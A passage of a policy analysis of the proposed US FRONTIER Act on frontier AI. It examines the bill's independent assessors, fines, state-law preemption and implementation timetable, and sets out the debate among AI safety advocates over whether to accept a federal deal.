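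The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. If an IVO determined that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. An imminent catastrophic risk would still have to be reported to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The public would see only part of this. The publication duty covers the regular reports but not the opinion in step 6 or the supplemental reports. People could therefore keep reading a favorable assessment for months after the IVO had told the government it was no longer valid. A developer could also redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are much of what an IVO assesses. The Under Secretary could review a redaction that seemed too broad, but the bill doesn't say the developer would then have to publish the text.

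### Who pays the assessor

The bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO and provides no other source of money, so the developer would pay. Bullock's objection to developer-paid audits in Illinois therefore also applies here. The July bill may make the problem worse, because so few companies would count as very large developers. An IVO that lost one client could lose a large part of its income, and the bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO it finds too critical.

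The bill directly restricts compliance auditors' financial ties to their clients. For IVOs, it requires independence from the industry but leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who could ban contingent fees and limit a developer's freedom to switch IVOs, or could require only disclosure.

The main pressure in the other direction is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turn out to have had inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its license if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing. The June draft had no such exception, so an IVO could have lost its license because its client ignored good advice.

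However, the threat works only if the Under Secretary can tell that an IVO missed something. That requires either government staff who can assess a frontier model themselves or a catastrophe that makes the mistake obvious.

Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs careful, because the July bill would give them immunity except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. A plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules would win automatically. Nobody could recover property losses from an IVO.

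There is a reasonable case for some immunity. A catastrophe could cost far more than an assessor could pay or insure against, so few qualified organizations might apply without that protection. But Bullock thinks that in the end only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies in Illinois from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. The federal bill mostly removes that prospect for the IVO, though not for the developer. A cap on damages would have kept some of the deterrent.

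### Fines and lawsuits

The Under Secretary could not impose a fine or go to court. Any lawsuit would have to come from the US Attorney General or from a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the companies' reports.

| Violation of the July bill | Fine for each day | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish a framework or report an incident | Up to $1 million | US Attorney General and participating states |
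| Denying an IVO access or not responding to its report | Up to $1 million | US Attorney General and participating states |
| Operating without registration | $10,000 | US Attorney General and participating states |
| Violating an emergency order | Up to $10 million | US Attorney General |

The burden of a $1 million daily fine depends on a company's revenue. A developer that had just passed $5 billion in revenue over three years would have averaged about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would take more than a fifth of its daily revenue. It would take less than 1% for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Both the June draft and the July bill use fixed amounts, whereas Anthropic suggested penalties that rise with global revenue.

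State attorneys general could no longer enforce their own frontier laws on the preempted subjects, but they could enforce the federal one. They would also see supplemental reports withheld from the public. Their role could matter a great deal if the Justice Department, whose AI litigation task force currently exists to sue states, were reluctant to sue AI companies.

But the federal government could halt a state's case by filing its own. Suppose California notified the US Attorney General, as the bill requires, and then sued a developer for hiding an incident. If the Attorney General then sued over the same violation, a court would have to halt California's case until the federal one ended. California could resume its case if the federal one were dismissed without resolving the merits. The bill doesn't provide for California to resume after a binding resolution, which could include a settlement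 for a small fine. If the Attorney General had sued first, no state could sue over that violation while the federal case was pending.

The states would therefore be a useful backup if the Justice Department did nothing, but a poor one if it sued and settled for a small penalty. A court could reduce that risk by hearing the states' objections before approving a settlement, but the bill doesn't require this.

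### If a developer ignores the advice

The July bill still sets no fine simply for ignoring an IVO's advice, a gap that Bullock found in the June draft. One way the Under Secretary could try to close the gap is to read a provision requiring rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license" as a power to make developers carry out corrections. But the provision appears in a list of rules about licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a court could easily decide that it means corrective action by the IVO. The bill's list of finable violations also doesn't include breaking such a rule.

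The other way, less obvious but stronger, is through developers' own frameworks. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for their contents. A rule could require every very large developer to promise in its framework to carry out its IVO's corrections or explain to the Under Secretary why a different fix is as good. A developer that ignored its IVO would then be violating its framework and could be fined up to $1 million a day.

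A developer would reply that Congress had described how to respond to an IVO and had chosen not to require obedience. That argument has some force, particularly because the sponsors call the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so the Under Secretary could not count on winning a close case. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence that makes it a violation to leave safeguards inadequate after an IVO's final opinion. The developer would need some way to appeal, since IVOs will sometimes be wrong.

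### A timetable for the July bill

The July bill sets deadlines for some steps but not for licensing the first IVO. The timetable below assumes that a new Congress enacts the same text on March 1, 2027, and that the Under Secretary meets every deadline. It also assumes that licensing takes six months once the rules exist, that a developer takes the full year allowed for hiring an IVO, and that the IVO's first report comes six months later.

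| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Preemption begins; developers owe transparency reports on new models |
| August 28, 2027 | Rules on frameworks and IVO licensing are due, as is a system for receiving incident reports |
| February 28, 2028 | The Under Secretary licenses the first IVO (assumed) |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published frameworks, hired compliance auditors and registered |
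| February 28, 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| August 28, 2029 | The first IVO report is due |
| September 27, 2029 | The public must be able to read a redacted copy |

On these assumptions, the public would first see an IVO's assessment almost 31 months after preemption began. The wait could be shorter if developers hired IVOs early. It could also be much longer, because licensing time is added to fixed steps that take up to 25 months, and ARI expects the market for assessors to take years to set up. If licensing took two years, the first assessment might not appear until 2031.

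Even the 180-day deadline would be hard to meet, because the Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules, consider public comments and issue final rules while setting up an office for which the bill authorizes no money.

The states would lose less in the meantime than these dates suggest, because no state requires an assessment of whether safeguards are adequate. But on the sponsors' reading of the bill, California could not enforce its framework requirement for the year before the federal one began. Developers would have to file federal incident reports through a system that might not exist for six months, and states could not require their own reports during that time. Illinois would also lose its audits, which would have started in January 2028, two months before developers had to hire federal compliance auditors.

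The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, says that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". That is a fair description of the finished system, but of those functions, only transparency reporting would be in operation on the first day.

The June draft required large developers to retain an IVO within a year of enactment, whether or not CAISI had licensed any. It gave CAISI no deadline for its licensing rules, so companies might have had a duty they couldn't fulfill. The July bill fixes this by starting the period for retaining an IVO when the Under Secretary licenses one with room for a client. But an Under Secretary who never licensed one could postpone the duty forever. Courts can order an agency to issue overdue rules, but a suit over a license would be harder to win because the bill sets no date for granting one.

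The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. The reports would reveal a delay but would not restore the states' powers.

### Federal expertise and federal reluctance

The best argument for federal administration is Bullock's point about capacity. He is probably right that no state could build a licensing system as good as a federal one. Duplicating the system in several states would also be wasteful because there are so few frontier developers and qualified evaluators.

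However, the comparison is with what the federal government could do rather than with CAISI as it is now. With $10 million, an acting head and no recent publications, CAISI has no obvious lead over a large state that decided to spend substantially on the problem. The $100 million in the June draft would help make the argument true, but the July bill is based on the same argument and doesn't include that funding.

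Funding would not help if the Commerce Department didn't want to regulate. The department could legally write minimal requirements for frameworks, license undemanding IVOs and never order an extra assessment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is skeptical about AI safety, but his department took action against Fable 5. This suggests an unpredictable regulator more than a consistently lenient one, which is bad for both developers and the public.

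Bullock's argument for building the legal structure before an emergency is still a good reason to establish and fund the office. It is a much weaker reason to preempt state rules before the office has shown it will act, because an inactive federal program does no harm if states can still enforce their own laws.

Preemption also makes it more harmful for a court to read the Under Secretary's powers narrowly. A judge could rule that Congress never gave the Under Secretary power to order corrections, and also that the bill preempts a state law requiring them after an outside review of catastrophic risk. No government could then make the developer fix a serious weakness until the risk was bad enough for an emergency order.

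## Why AI safety advocates disagree about accepting a deal

The day after Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, Shakeel Hashim called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. He also reported, in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that AI safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough. Most wanted audits and incident reports, but they differed on whether to give up state laws for a federal program that then had little money and few staff.

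### The case for a narrow trade now

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for a deal in autumn 2025, before any of the 2026 bills existed. He describes a narrow debate in which safety advocates are gaining ground against "accelerationists", who want AI developed quickly and with little regulation. In the broader debate, where voters worry about jobs and children, both factions are losing influence to larger groups with simpler demands. Leicht thinks safety advocates mistake their gains in the narrow debate for gains in AI policy as a whole. He therefore argues that both factions should settle while they still have some control over the subject.

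By 2026 Leicht was stressing federal capacity. Hashim cites him as saying that enacting the June draft would start building the federal infrastructure that AI governance needs, and adds that waiting for a Democratic Congress to do better would cost time. In July, Leicht called the FRONTIER Act "actually worth going for", according to a collection of statements from Rep. Trahan's office. He thought federal outside evaluation would quickly give the government something better than hurried responses by the executive branch, and would show officials how companies use their own models internally.

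Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, liked the July bill because it would apply one federal standard to a handful of companies and "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". He expected licensed assessors to adapt as the technology changed. Hammond's statement doesn't mention preemption, but his colleague King defends it in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, arguing that separate state rules on audits and reporting would duplicate one another and might conflict. King wants the House to pass the bill with its preemption clause.

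The capacity argument works only if the bill creates capacity. A post on the forum LessWrong disputes that in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and the July bill authorizes no money for the new Under Secretary. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, but accepts that this could happen outside the bill. Congress could therefore build some federal expertise without preempting state law, as the House Science Committee's CAISI bill would, though with only a fifth of the money in the June draft.

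### The case for a trade with changes

Bullock criticized both sides in June. He thought people who rejected the draft outright had missed how urgent the situation was. He expected that, without a statute, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies would handle each dangerous model as it came, as they had with Fable 5. He asked critics to help fix the draft or propose a serious alternative, because "continuing to do nothing indefinitely is no longer a defensible course of action". But he would not give up every state law on model development in return, and he judged the draft "net-negative" as written.

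A month later, after the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects, he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The new terms were close to the trade he had already described as reasonable. He still saw flaws and thought it would be hard to get such a bill through Congress.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called the July bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained, without naming them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on AI auditing, so it had as much reason as anyone to value what the bill offered. It still wanted clearer audit provisions and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

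Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, worried that a court might strike down the June draft's disclosure rules but leave its preemption in force. In *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026), a post on his institute's blog, he proposed linking the sections so that if one were struck down, the others would be too, and Congress would have to negotiate again.

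### The case for refusing, or for a much higher price

Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft's preemption would be a "generational mistake". He argued that for two decades state lawmakers had held technology companies to account while Congress stalled.

In a June letter, Demand Progress and other groups objected to trading anything for a ban on state regulation. They called the ban "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping."

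Their best argument is about the cost of lawsuits. Even if Out of Control is right that the June clause would leave most state AI laws alone, companies could still claim that a law on chatbots or lending regulated model development. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop the case rather than litigate for years. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," the groups wrote. As an example of such a claim, they pointed to California's AB 1064, a bill on AI systems that endanger children. Critics said that complying with it would force companies to change how they trained their models. The argument is weaker against the July bill, which expressly protects state laws on minors, but companies could still challenge a consumer protection law this way.

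The coalition said Congress should leave state laws alone until it offers "far stronger protections" in each area it would take over. By that standard, a strong federal audit program would not justify displacing a state law on discrimination.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, wanted the White House's March plan to spare state laws on frontier risk. The July bill displaces the main state frontier duties and spares most other state laws. But it also creates federal duties that the March plan lacked, so his objection to the plan doesn't show whether he would oppose the bill.

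### From June to July

| | June draft | July bill | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Worth the trade | "Worth going for" | Accepts it as part of a deal |
| Bullock | Net-negative as written | Best AI safety bill yet | Accepts a one-to-one exchange |
| Nat Purser, AVERI | Had concerns | Strongest proposal to date | Welcomed the narrower clause |
| ARI | "Generational mistake" | Better, but needs critical changes | Objects to the clause as written |

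Trahan's office chose which statements to publish, and most of them praise the bill without mentioning preemption. Calvin could prefer the July bill to the June draft and still oppose the July bill's preemption clause. Among the safety groups quoted, only AVERI discussed preemption directly. Its policy director, Nat Purser, said the narrower clause and strong audits should give people confidence in Congress, while AVERI itself asked for the clause to take effect later.

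ARI was not in the collection, but its tone changed too. According to ARI, Carson was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some concerns but thought preemption still left "a serious hole" in oversight. The narrower clause clearly made these groups more willing to work with the sponsors, but not all of them accepted the trade.

### The Alliance for Secure AI

The Alliance for Secure AI opposed the June draft, but its staff praised the July bill. In mid-June its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". The Alliance also signed the coalition letter asking Congress to reject the draft.

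In late July, Trahan's office quoted Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now calling the new bill the strongest federal frontier AI bill to date. Knapp said it wasn't perfect and credited the states' work, but did not mention preemption. Days later he published an op-ed as the Alliance's senior policy manager, so the two organizations at least share staff.

Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, urges Congress not to let the dispute over preemption block a federal framework. He seems to be asking Congress to pass the framework without preemption, rather than asking safety advocates to give way. He says the feared patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality", describes preemption as a losing issue with voters, and wants Congress to spend its effort on measures with broader support. He doesn't say whether the Alliance would oppose a final bill that included preemption.

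### How soon dangerous systems will arrive

People on both sides think AI is advancing quickly. Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms partly because January 2027 seemed far off to him in generations of AI models. Bullock thinks AI might require serious regulation within two years. The coalition that rejected the June draft cited the technology's speed as a reason to leave the states free to respond.

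The evidence from 2026, particularly the Hugging Face attack, gives some reason for urgency. METR found in October that Anthropic's models posed low risk, but that finding doesn't cover later models.

The prospect of an early catastrophe is not necessarily a reason to accept the proposed bills. Parshall called the June draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill. He noted that after the Hugging Face attack, the draft would have required OpenAI to send the government a confidential report, but not to stop using either model. The July bill added emergency orders, which would help with dangers officials had already recognized, but its outside assessments might not reach the public until late 2029.

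Someone who expects dangerous systems by 2028 has good reason to want a federal office soon, and equally good reason to keep state duties in force while that office gets started. AVERI's condition would satisfy both concerns. The late-2026 bills would also preserve state laws, but every month that Congress waits delays when federal evaluators could begin work, and the SAFE AI Act would add 18 months after enactment.

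### Whether states would pass stronger laws

Giving up the states' power to regulate AI matters little if they would never have used it. Opponents of a trade can point to Illinois's audit requirement as evidence that states would use it. Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states, but most have little to do with frontier models, so the count is evidence of interest in AI more than of willingness to restrict the largest developers.

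State laws can also lose strength before they take effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on some risky releases. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with language from SB 53. As with California's SB 1047, the legislature had passed a stronger bill than the governor was willing to sign.

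California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to take up the November report that proposed monitors inside AI laboratories, so a stronger state law in 2027 is fairly likely. The July bill would have stopped California from requiring those monitors, so by December its preemption would have been a larger concession than it seemed in July.

### Whether Congress would act again

Some supporters think Congress could build on a first federal law. King argues that later legislation could replace the July bill's outdated details, such as its computing threshold, while keeping the system of outside assessors. Parshall made a similar case for the June draft and saw another advantage in its preemption, which would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. "Whichever side likes the deal less in 2029" could let the preemption end, and negotiators would by then have three years of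 audit reports and incident data.

The 2003 renewal of federal credit-reporting law gives some support to the argument that a sunset clause would bring developers back to negotiate. But the July bill dropped the sunset clause, so its supporters can no longer count on that deadline.

Parshall also found the sponsors' speed encouraging. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, he called seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill fast for Congress on any subject. But this only shows that two motivated offices could move quickly, and the bill then stalled in committee. Hashim noted in June that the federal route had so far produced no wins on frontier safety, and by early December it still had not produced a law.

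Congress evidently still wants to legislate, and the late-2026 bills cover dangers that their sponsors left out in July. But none of the three new bills has become law, so a safety advocate has little reason to assume that Congress would promptly amend a law once preemption had removed developers' main reason to ask for legislation.

### Whether bargaining power grows with time

Leicht thought neither movement-building nor "warning shots" (alarming incidents short of disaster) would give frontier safety advocates much more leverage. He also expected the opening for frontier legislation to shrink after the midterms.

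Money was part of his reasoning. He described how Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, could call congressional offices, mention its $100 million, and tell them which safety groups not to talk to. An office might ignore such a threat over child safety, which voters care about, but drop a frontier AI clause that few voters had heard of. He thought safety donors could protect some members of Congress, but not all.

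So far the prediction looks too pessimistic. In June, Hashim thought the sponsors were unlikely to narrow their preemption clause because some senior Republicans already found it too narrow. They narrowed it within seven weeks, after more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it, and King credits the criticism for the change. By December, none of the three leading frontier bills would have preempted stronger state laws, and all three would have given the government more power than the June draft did. The money wasn't all on one side either. Transformer reported in June that Leading the Future and Public First, a super PAC that favors AI safety, both planned to support the same Republican congressman in Oklahoma.

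Refusing a deal has led to better bills, but none has become law. Leicht had warned that even a sympathetic Democratic majority was unlikely to get a partisan bill through the Senate, and nothing has yet proved him wrong. If Republicans ask for preemption in return for their votes, safety advocates will face the same choice again in 2027, when they will have stronger drafts to cite but also more capable models to worry about.

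A sponsor can also drop a promised provision before introducing a bill. In June, a Trahan aide told Hashim that the introduced bill would require companies to do what their assessors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The July bill left out this requirement, which would have met one of the safety community's main demands. Advocates therefore have a sound reason to wait for the final text before endorsing a deal.

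The groups that opposed the June draft probably lost little by waiting, but this doesn't show that they were right to wait, partly because accepting wouldn't have achieved much. With both parties' leaders unenthusiastic about the draft, Hashim doubted that safety advocates would determine whether it passed. A better test of waiting will come when a deal has a realistic chance of passing and their support could decide the outcome.

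### What safety advocates owe their allies

Child safety groups, unions and consumer advocates helped AI safety advocates defeat the 2025 moratorium. Leicht thinks this alliance formed easily because the moratorium threatened state laws that each group valued. He expects it to break up when the groups want different federal bills, so he was willing to trade away some state laws that mattered mainly to the other groups.

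Such a trade would lose safety groups their allies' trust, and Leicht proposed to manage this by keeping the early talks private. Organizations with close ties to the coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while signaling to Congress that they wouldn't fight the deal. He admits that safety groups would be harmed if the talks became known and the deal failed. The risk seems larger than he allows, because allies who discovered the arrangement would have reason to doubt the safety groups' public positions even if the bill passed.

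His doubts about the alliance have some support. In June 2026, Senator Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine AI preemption with children's online safety legislation, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Such a deal could satisfy some child safety groups without including any frontier safety rules, and those groups have no obligation to hold out for them.

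Not all child safety groups would accept preemption in return for minor concessions, though. *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), an essay in The Daily Signal, argued that broad preemption would require a far more comprehensive package than Congress had passed, including age verification for pornography websites. Parshall reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers gave the June draft a "hard no". A frontier safety group that supported the draft would have been going against allies who had already rejected it.

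The July bill made that choice easier. It spares state laws on children and most rules on how companies use AI, so safety groups could accept it without giving up most of what their allies had won. ARI still worries about patients and consumers, but because of a drafting problem that the sponsors could easily fix. Unions and consumer groups that want a federal floor on every subject might still object, but with that fix, the bill would mainly limit state powers that safety advocates themselves had fought for.
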